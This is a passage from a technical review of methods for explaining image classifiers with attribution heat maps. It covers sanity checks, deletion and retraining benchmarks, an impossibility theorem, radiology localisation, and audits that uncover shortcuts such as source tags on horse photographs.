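Each layer mixes the relevances for the two diseases and shrinks the difference between them to 30% of its previous size, so the maps are almost the same after five layers. Negative shares can prevent this. If the neurons' shares were (3, −2) and (−1, 2), the relevances after two layers would be (11, −10) for one disease and (−5, 6) for the other, with opposite signs at each input.

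Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1 if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-1 matrix maps every input to the same pattern, and only the scale differs. Software usually normalises the colours of a heat map, which removes the difference in scale. Because the theorem describes infinitely many layers and real networks have few, Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect.

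One study tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images. It replaced the relevance in a late layer with two random vectors in turn, sent each back to the input and measured the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified backpropagation methods. A separate test compared the map of the correct class with the map of a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), where 1 means the maps are identical. The SSIM was close to 1 for the methods whose results had converged to the same direction and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

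| Rule or method | Does the map converge? |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, according to both the proof and the tests |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in the tests |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Only in the convolutional layers |
| Basic rule | No |
| DeepLIFT | No |

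The epsilon rule with a small ε is nearly the same as the basic rule, so it should be safe too. The gamma rule approaches α = 1, β = 0 as γ increases, so a large γ carries the same risk. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because positive and negative contributions can influence each other as they move backwards. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

Combining rules has limited benefit. On VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers, the combined rule's maps changed when the weights were randomised, but mostly in how bright each area was. The details within each area stayed the same. The combination didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50 because that network has many convolutional layers and only one fully connected layer.

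A map that ignores the last layer can't distinguish information a network contains from information it uses. If an internal feature encodes the patient's sex, a fully converged map is the same whether the last layer gives that feature a weight of 0 or 1, so the map can't show whether the network uses sex as a shortcut.

These methods may still be useful for some purposes. Sixt and colleagues mention a study that used α = 1, β = 0 to explain Alzheimer's diagnoses from brain scans, where local features might be enough because the whole brain is affected. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that modified backpropagation has successfully detected spurious correlations, and explains this by arguing that the maps show which information from the image the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. A map can therefore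 help an auditor find a shortcut, but a marker that appears on it may still have no effect on the class score.

### Disputes about the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. For example, an MNIST image contains only a digit on an empty background. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network should use the digit too. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike, so their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

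Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. They added shapes to some of the digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. They also combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into an image whose label depended on only one of them. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave a different map for a random network.

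This shows that guided backpropagation does depend on the network in some tasks, but the evidence is only example maps, without similarity scores. The networks also differed in their early layers, so a method that ignored only the last layers could have passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such tests.

Preprocessing can also change whether a method passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients pass if the comparison keeps the signs. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods. One extreme pixel can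 then compress all the others into a narrow range. Hedström and colleagues recommend dividing each map by the square root of its mean squared value instead.

Binder and colleagues' main objection is that the similarity measures reward noise. One factor in the SSIM of two patches A and B is

(2 · σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C),

where σAB is the covariance, σA² and σB² are the variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0. With variances of 0.04 and C = 0.0009, this factor is only 0.011. A "method" that ignored the network and drew random pixels each time would therefore do extremely well on the test. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

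Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the output downwards. If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can use it, whether trained or random, so a faithful map must leave it dark in both cases. Areas with large activations also tend to remain important after randomisation. If two groups with the same number of neurons feed a neuron with random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large and its total contribution is positive, the other group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the original output in networks such as ResNet-34.

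The objections matter in practice because the choice of test changes which methods do best. Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation had done worse than these three in the randomisation test. Several of the team also developed LRP, so they have a stake in the dispute, but their argument about noise is still sound.

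Their defence of LRP doesn't account for all of Sixt and colleagues' evidence. The comparison between the correct class and a random class uses the same trained network for both maps, so partly preserved activations cannot explain why the maps are nearly identical. Features shared by some classes are also unlikely to explain an SSIM close to 1 when the other class is chosen at random.

Hedström and colleagues first presented two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the network from the input upwards. In their experiments, this raised the SSIM of plain gradients and SmoothGrad, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the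 removed noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

Efficient MPRT compares the complexity of the maps before and after randomising the whole network. It sorts the attributions into bins by value and computes the entropy, −Σ p · log p, where p is the share of pixels in each bin. Suppose 90% of a trained network's attributions fall in one bin and 10% in another, while a random network's attributions are spread equally over four bins. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 1.39, and the score is the relative increase, about 3.3. A method that always returns noise would score about 0, so noise is no longer rewarded. However, the score doesn't depend on where the attributions are. If randomising the network moved a bright region from the marker to the lung without changing its values, the score would also be 0.

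Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that pass. Even a clear pass doesn't mean a map is correct. For example, the plain gradient misses the marker in the saturated toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), but random weights often produce non-zero slopes, so the map changes and the method passes. A failure is more informative on tasks where correct maps for the trained and randomized networks should differ, because it shows that the method can't be relied on to reveal what the network has learned.

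### Stability in medical images

A useful map should also stay roughly the same when an irrelevant detail of the image changes. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten methods with four convolutional networks and four vision transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and chest radiographs of children. To imitate ordinary variation in image quality, they lowered the contrast, applied JPEG compression or added speckle noise. The table shows results for skin images, and the method columns give the average SSIM between the maps of the original and altered images.

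| Change | ResNet-50 accuracy | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad | ViT accuracy | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | – | – | 0.93 | – | – |
| Lower contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The row for lower contrast is the most informative because the networks were nearly as accurate as before. Compression and speckle noise lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points, so the networks may have used different parts of the images, in which case a faithful map should change. SmoothGrad's values are about equally low for all three changes, possibly because the method adds its own random noise each time it runs.

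The ranking also depends on how stability is measured. Repetto and colleagues introduced an agreement score that first averages each map over areas of 3 × 3 pixels, so a bright spot that moves by one pixel has little effect on the score. On the transformer in the table, LibraGrad scored 0.79 under compression and AttnLRP 0.59, the reverse of their order by SSIM. The coarse maps of the Grad-CAM family have an advantage on both measures because they contain little fine detail to change. An edge detector could also be very stable, so stability measures cannot replace the randomisation tests.

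The study kept only positive attributions, so its results don't show whether evidence against a disease is stable. People can also alter maps deliberately, for instance by making changes to an image that are too small to see and don't affect the predicted class.

Adding a constant to every pixel is a stricter test, because a second network can compensate for it exactly. For example, a linear classifier with weights of 2 and −1 and no bias gives an image with pixel values of 1 and 0 a score of 2, and gradient times input gives the map (2, 0). If 1 is added to both pixels, a second classifier with the same weights and a bias of −1 also gives a score of 2, and the two classifiers' scores match in this way for every image. But the map is now (4, −1), so the black pixel has gained an attribution although its effect on the score is the same.

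The plain gradient is (2, −1) in both cases. Integrated gradients change in the same way as gradient times input if the reference image remains at zero, but stay at (2, 0) if the reference is shifted by the same constant. Grad-CAM doesn't change if the first layer's biases fully cancel the shift, because all later activations and gradients are the same. Networks compared in a search for shortcuts should therefore all use the same preprocessing.

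Comparisons between separately trained networks are harder to interpret. According to Repetto and colleagues, Arun and colleagues compared maps of radiology images between networks with the same architecture and between different architectures. Low agreement can come from the attribution method or from the networks themselves. For example, if a lesion and a marker predict the label equally well in the training data, one training run may produce a network that uses only the lesion and another a network that uses only the marker. Correct maps for these two networks would have no bright pixels in common. Removing the marker from the image and running both networks again would test for this difference. If it exists, only the second network's score would fall.

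## Whether the map marks the pixels the model used

A map can change with the trained weights, and so pass the randomisation tests, but still mark pixels the model didn't use. In most tests of faithfulness, researchers remove the pixels the map ranks highest and check whether the model performs worse. The results depend on what replaces the pixels and on whether the researchers retrain the model afterwards. Comparing the map with a radiologist's outline of the disease tests localisation instead, and can lead to the opposite conclusion.

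### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. In a deletion test, researchers divide the image into patches and cover them one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and record the probability of the class after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image changed. A faithful map should have a small area for deletion, because the probability falls early, and a large one for insertion, because it rises early.

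Suppose a radiograph has four patches: a marker, a lesion, clear lung and empty film. The classifier relies only on the marker and gives a pneumonia probability of 0.9 with it and 0.1 without it.

| Order of patches | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Marker last | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
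| Average over random orders | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the average deletion area over 200 images of hands was 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for a random order. The average insertion area was 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for the random order. Grad-CAM++ did worse than Grad-CAM, with a deletion area of 0.110 and an insertion area of 0.774, although its maps fitted the fingers more tightly.

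Redundant evidence weakens the insertion test. The toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) reaches its full score as soon as either the lesion or the marker is back in the image. With four patches, a map that ranks the lesion first and the marker last has an insertion area of 0.875, the same as a map that ranks both at the top. Their deletion areas differ, at 0.875 for the first map and 0.375 for the second, because the score falls only when both features are gone.

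### Images unlike the training data

As with occlusion, the probability may fall because the network never saw covered patches in training, even if the evidence is still there. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

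The choice of replacement therefore matters. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four replacements on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The table gives deletion areas averaged over the three classes. Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout both weight the transformer's attention by gradients, and gradient attention rollout also combines the attention of all layers.

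| Order of removal | Black | Image's own minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every order gave nearly the same area, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black value lay outside the range of the test scans, so the network's confidence probably fell whichever patches were blacked out first. Attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculations instead of painting over it, separated all the methods in the table from the random order.

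Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. This conclusion is too strong for the two best methods, which differ by at most 0.01 in any column and have overlapping confidence intervals. Grad-CAM's lead over the random order changed much more, from 0.008 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking.

HiResCAM's guarantee covers networks with a single fully connected layer after the feature maps. In this model, a second transformer combines the slices of the scan, so HiResCAM's weak result doesn't contradict the guarantee. The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, but a map can be faithful to a poor model. A bigger limitation is that the study tested one model on 116 scans.

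The study also shows that the deletion score depends heavily on having a separate map for each class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, with absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, raised the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline's 0.512. Two methods that use only attention, and so give the same map for every class, scored 0.407 and 0.413.

The reliability of a removal test also depends on which regions are removed first. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) rated the reliability of one such test on satellite images. When removed regions were replaced with the mean value, the rating was 0.75 if the least relevant regions went first and 0.64 if the most relevant went first. One reason is that removing the most relevant region may change little if other large regions contain similar information.

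### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of strange images with ROAR (remove and retrain). They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. Then they train a new network from random weights on the changed training images and measure its accuracy on the changed test images. The new network was trained on such images, so their strangeness no longer explains a fall in accuracy. A map gets a better score when the accuracy is lower.

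They ran the test with ResNet-50 on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random order at every level of removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad was also worse than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy maps and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. Squaring the maps without adding noise put the three basic methods slightly ahead of random, possibly because ranking by signed values puts pixels with strong negative attributions last. The study didn't include Grad-CAM, LRP or DeepLIFT.

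ROAR measures how much useful information the removed pixels held for a new network, not how much the original network used them. Suppose every sick patient's film has both a lesion and a marker, every healthy patient's film has neither, and the original network uses only the marker. A faithful map selects the marker. Once the marker is removed, the new network learns to use the lesion and is just as accurate, so the faithful map looks worthless. A map that selects both features scores better, although the original network never used the lesion. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can delay the fall in accuracy, and they remove pixels in several steps to make a sudden drop visible. In this example, though, the drop would come when the lesion is removed, so it still wouldn't show which feature the original network used.

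Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. Only 4 of its 16 features carried the signal, but all 16 shared a source of noise. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 features without signal first. When features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly if the model stayed fixed, but if the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR showed the ranking to be wrong.

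However, the best linear model for these data generally also gives weight to the other 12 features, because they help it cancel the disturbance, as in Kindermans and colleagues' two-number example. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model relied on those features, and ROAR correctly showed where the signal was.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds. Accuracy after retraining was very different for the two methods, although neither used any information about a model.

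| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| One rectangle | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing area. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but when Song and colleagues blurred existing maps, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. In their smallest example, the label equals the first of two pixels, and the map marks one pixel or the other depending on the model. A processing step that makes every map mark the first pixel removes all information about the model from the maps but improves the score.

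This bias casts doubt on Grad-CAM's good results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while accuracy for integrated gradients didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought its result close to Grad-CAM's. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients scored poorly despite satisfying completeness. Deletion tests that compare a smooth map with scattered random pixels may have the same bias, so random blocks would be a fairer control.

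ROAD (remove and debias) is an alternative that takes less computation. It fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, which estimates each one from its neighbours and adds noise, as *H-Sets* (2026) describes. This makes the image less strange without retraining the model. It should also hide the outline of the removed area. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this outline can leak information in ordinary deletion and insertion tests, as when a bird-shaped hole still suggests a bird. But ROAD still favours blurry maps. In Song and colleagues' tests, blurring a map improved its ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

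### Conflicting benchmarks

Recent comparisons disagree on which method is best. Grad-CAM was among the best on breast MRI, but *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that it did worst on ResNet-18. The paper used certified maps, in which a pixel's status provably stays the same under a limited amount of noise. Removing each map's top pixels lowered the model's confidence most for LRP and for RISE, which estimates importance from many randomly masked copies of the image, and least for Grad-CAM.

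Deletion areas from different studies aren't comparable either, because they depend on the model's initial confidence and on what replaces the deleted pixels. Grad-CAM's deletion area was 0.081 for sign language and 0.336 for breast MRI, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports 0.286 for a transformer on ImageNet. An area means little unless the same model is also tested with pixels deleted in random order.

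The tests can disagree even with the same models. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) shows that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion rank methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can score higher than leading methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that common removal tests often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones. A method's good average score in a published benchmark is therefore weak evidence that its map of another model is correct.

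### The impossibility theorem

A user who sees a bright marker on a map usually wants to know how the score would change if the marker did. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for an important group of methods, a user may be unable to predict this from the map alone any better than by guessing.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of one function per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

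There are two further assumptions. The first is that the pixel can vary over an interval around its current value, and that the reference lies at least partly outside the interval the user cares about. The second is that the possible models include piecewise linear functions that can match the behaviour in question near the image. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as a score that changes with the pixel and one that doesn't. Under these assumptions, any decision rule based only on the attributions has a guaranteed detection rate no higher than its worst false alarm rate, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss.

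A one-pixel input containing only a marker illustrates this. The marker's brightness, m, is 1 in the image and 0 in the reference. Because there is only one pixel, completeness requires its attribution to equal the model's score for the image minus its score for the reference.

| Score as a function of m | m = 0 | m = 0.9 | m = 1 | m = 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
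| 2m up to m = 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3m up to m = 0.5, then 2 − m | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −m up to m = 0.5, then m − 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a slightly brighter marker raises the score in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. The fourth model responds to small changes in the image exactly as strongly as the first, but its attribution is 0.

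Each of these attributions correctly divides the difference between two known scores, but the user is asking about other images, in which the marker is a little brighter or fainter. The proof keeps the model fixed near the original image and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value.

The theorem describes the worst case, so trained networks could be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten networks on each of three datasets of small images. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the maps identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. All the methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, performed close to random guessing. Single pixels are a harsh test, however, because a marker covers many pixels and people read maps by region. The theorem also extends to groups of pixels.

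Heat maps can still answer some questions. The plain gradient correctly shows how a small enough change to the image affects the model's output, though this is little help in predicting what happens when a marker is removed. Using the same radiograph without the marker as the reference also avoids the problem, because the reference is then the image the user is asking about.

Running the model repeatedly on changed images also works. For one pixel, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test with no false alarms and a detection rate of at least

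1 − (1 − 2ε / (L · δ))ⁿ,

where n is the number of runs, δ is the largest change to the pixel, ε is the smallest effect that counts, and L is a limit on how steep the model can be. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. For ten pixels of a watermark, a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the test has to try combinations of values. Checking one specific change, such as covering the whole watermark, takes only two runs.

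In a different impossibility result, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributions to groups of features instead. Neighbouring pixels of a marker are strongly correlated, which is another reason to test the marker as a whole.

### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

The CheXlocalize study measured how well heat maps locate findings on chest radiographs from CheXpert, a large public dataset. It tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4. It tested DeepLIFT, LRP, occlusion and Eigen-CAM, which displays the main pattern in the feature maps, on DenseNet121. Each classifier was an ensemble of 30 networks. Two radiologists outlined ten findings to provide the correct answers, and three others outlined them separately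 as a human benchmark.

The main measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The researchers got an outline from each map by keeping only the pixels above a threshold. They also calculated a hit rate, the share of films in which the map's brightest pixel lay inside the correct outline. For the human benchmark, radiologists chose one point to use in place of the brightest pixel.

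Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hits. Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly higher than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, it was 128.1% higher. The radiologists' outlines therefore varied considerably too, and the benchmark is not an upper limit.

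Overlap depended strongly on the size and shape of the finding. In separate regressions with each property scaled from 0 to 1, the predicted overlap was 0.566 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, 0.425 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated, and 0.256 lower for the least rectangular than for the most rectangular. The number of separate areas had no significant effect. Overlap also tended to be higher when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over all findings.

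Grad-CAM's coarse grid can explain much of the effect of size. If its cells are 5 cm wide and a lesion measures 1 cm by 1 cm, a map that marks only the cell containing the lesion has an overlap of 1/25, or 0.04. An opacity of 10 cm by 10 cm that fills four cells can have an overlap of 1. The overlaps differ even if the model uses the right evidence in both cases.

A low score can also come from the model. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse for a thin tube. The network may also need only part of the tube to recognise it, or it may use something else that often appears on the same films. The overlap would be low in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which one is right.

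When a classifier relies on a shortcut, ranking two maps by localisation can reverse their order. The following results are for the four-patch classifier that relies only on the marker.

| Map | Deletion area | Overlap with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Marks the marker | 0.2 | 0 |
| Marks the lesion and ranks the marker last | 0.8 | 1 |

The first map fails the localisation test even though it is faithful and would reveal the shortcut, while the second passes but hides the shortcut. Even a map made without a model can have a high overlap. The heart is in roughly the same place on most chest films, so a fixed bright patch there would localise an enlarged heart fairly well.

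Localisation and faithfulness can also diverge in real networks. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* found that, at the final layer of ResNet-18, plain gradients and guided backpropagation were close to random on localisation, yet deleting pixels in the order their maps ranked them made the model's confidence fall steeply. Choosing a method's settings by localisation may therefore make its maps less faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) chose a configuration of its LRP variant this way, and that configuration scored 0.711 for localisation on a vision transformer. An auditor who copied such settings could suppress the marker they need the map to show.

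The main CheXlocalize results also leave out the films on which a shortcut is easiest to see, because they include only films on which the radiologists had outlined the finding. If a marker makes the classifier predict pneumonia in a healthy patient, there is no outline to compare with the map, so the error doesn't affect the localisation score.

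## From attribution maps to a confirmed shortcut

When an attribution map highlights a marker in a medical image, it suggests that the classifier relies on that marker, and an auditor can test this by changing the marker and seeing whether the classifier's output changes. Researchers developed most of this procedure on ordinary photographs, where the suspicious features were easy to see and edit.

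### The steps of an audit

1. Choose an output of the classifier and a set of images.
2. Compute attribution maps for all of them.
3. Look for bright regions that recur across images, by eye or with a clustering method.
4. Name a feature in such a region that could predict the label, such as a letter, a border or a shade of grey.
5. Count how often the feature occurs in each class of the training data.
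6. Change the feature, make a comparable change elsewhere as a control, and compare the effects on the class score.
7. Repair the data or the model, then repeat the test.

The first step should include images of healthy patients whom the classifier labels as sick. Shortcuts do much of their harm in these cases, and the images contain no lesion that could explain the classifier's score.

The count in the fifth step is a quick check on whether a marker could be a shortcut. If the marker appears on 40 of 100 pneumonia films and 4 of 100 other films, then 40 of the 44 marked films, or 91%, show pneumonia, so learning the marker helps a classifier a lot. If it appears on 20 films in each class, it doesn't predict pneumonia by itself, and the bright region probably has another explanation.

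The control in the sixth step separates the effect of losing the feature from the effect of editing the image at all. If covering the marker lowers the pneumonia score from 2.0 to 1.2, and covering an equally large patch of empty film lowers it from 2.0 to 1.7, then only 0.5 of the 0.8 drop is specific to the marker. Auditors should also insert the feature into images that lack it, because removing it has no effect when other evidence keeps the score saturated. Researchers have combined removal and insertion in a single edit by swapping the laterality markers of two radiographs.

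### The source tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer.

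One of the two was a deep convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. It summarises eight overlapping areas of the image separately, including each quarter, so it can weight a pattern in the bottom left corner differently from the same pattern elsewhere.

The network and the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses almost equally well. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks the true horses above the other images, was 81.60% and 80.45% respectively. But their LRP maps were very different. The network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner of some photographs, on a small tag naming the website they came from. The researchers then found such tags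 on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset. Nobody had reported the tags in the years when the dataset served as a benchmark.

They then edited the tag out of a horse photograph and into a picture of a sports car on a meadow.

| Image | Source tag | Does the Fisher vector classifier detect a horse? |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Present | Yes |
| Horse | Removed | No |
| Sports car | Absent | No |
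| Sports car | Added | Yes |

The car is the more convincing half of the experiment. Removing the tag might have damaged the horse photograph in some other way, but no damage to a picture of a car should turn it into a horse. The deep network provided a further control, since its output hardly changed when the tag disappeared. The Fisher vector classifier therefore used the tag, and the network, at least in this example, did not. (Researchers challenged this reading of the source-tag case in 2026.)

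Lapuschkin and colleagues also write that the classifier relied "mainly" on the tag. That can't be true of the class as a whole, because about four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag. For many of the untagged photographs, the maps highlighted the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses, another feature of the dataset and not of horses.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, and people tend to look where they expect to find something. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts the maps into groups so a person needs to check only a few examples from each.

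The first step is to compute an LRP map for every image of a class. The software then shrinks each map to 20 × 20 values by summing the relevance within each cell of a grid. This makes maps of different sizes comparable and reduces computation. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.

Next, the software links each map to its k most similar maps, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 6 for 400 maps, using natural logarithms). The links form a matrix W, with an entry of 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair. Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links. The graph Laplacian is

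L = D − W.

The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of groups of maps with no links between them. For example, if four maps are linked in two pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of images.

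A standard clustering method then uses the eigenvectors to assign each map to a group. The researchers also plotted the maps as points on a plane with t-SNE, which places similar items close together, but this step is optional.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the analysis produced four groups:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in an upright photograph
- a source tag in a wide photograph
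- hurdles and other riding equipment

The deep network's maps for the horse images formed one connected group, and so did the photographs themselves. The clusters of tagged images therefore appeared in the Fisher vector classifier's maps but not in the photographs.

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it treats the same feature in two places as two patterns, which is why a single tag produced two groups. A laterality marker that technicians place anywhere on the film could vary so much in position that the maps highlighting it form no group at all. SpRAy also can't determine whether a group is a shortcut. A person has to recognise that horses are legitimate evidence, riders are partly legitimate, and source tags are not.

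### Aeroplanes and the padded border

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had appeared to classify horses without one. The network needs square images, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue bands above and below the picture. One small group of aeroplane heat maps was bright along these bands. The researchers had missed this pattern when they earlier inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye.

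To test the suspicion, they replaced the repeated pixels with other kinds of padding and measured the aeroplane score. Every alternative lowered the average score on photographs of aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it only a little. Mirroring the picture into the strips or cropping it to a square also lowered it.

These falls alone are weak evidence, because an unfamiliar border could itself disturb the network. Photographs without an aeroplane provide stronger evidence, because sky-blue padding raised their aeroplane score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Uniform padding had a larger effect on the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which have it at the top and bottom, than on the roughly 900 upright ones, which have it at the sides. This fits the maps, where the bands at the top and bottom were the brightest.

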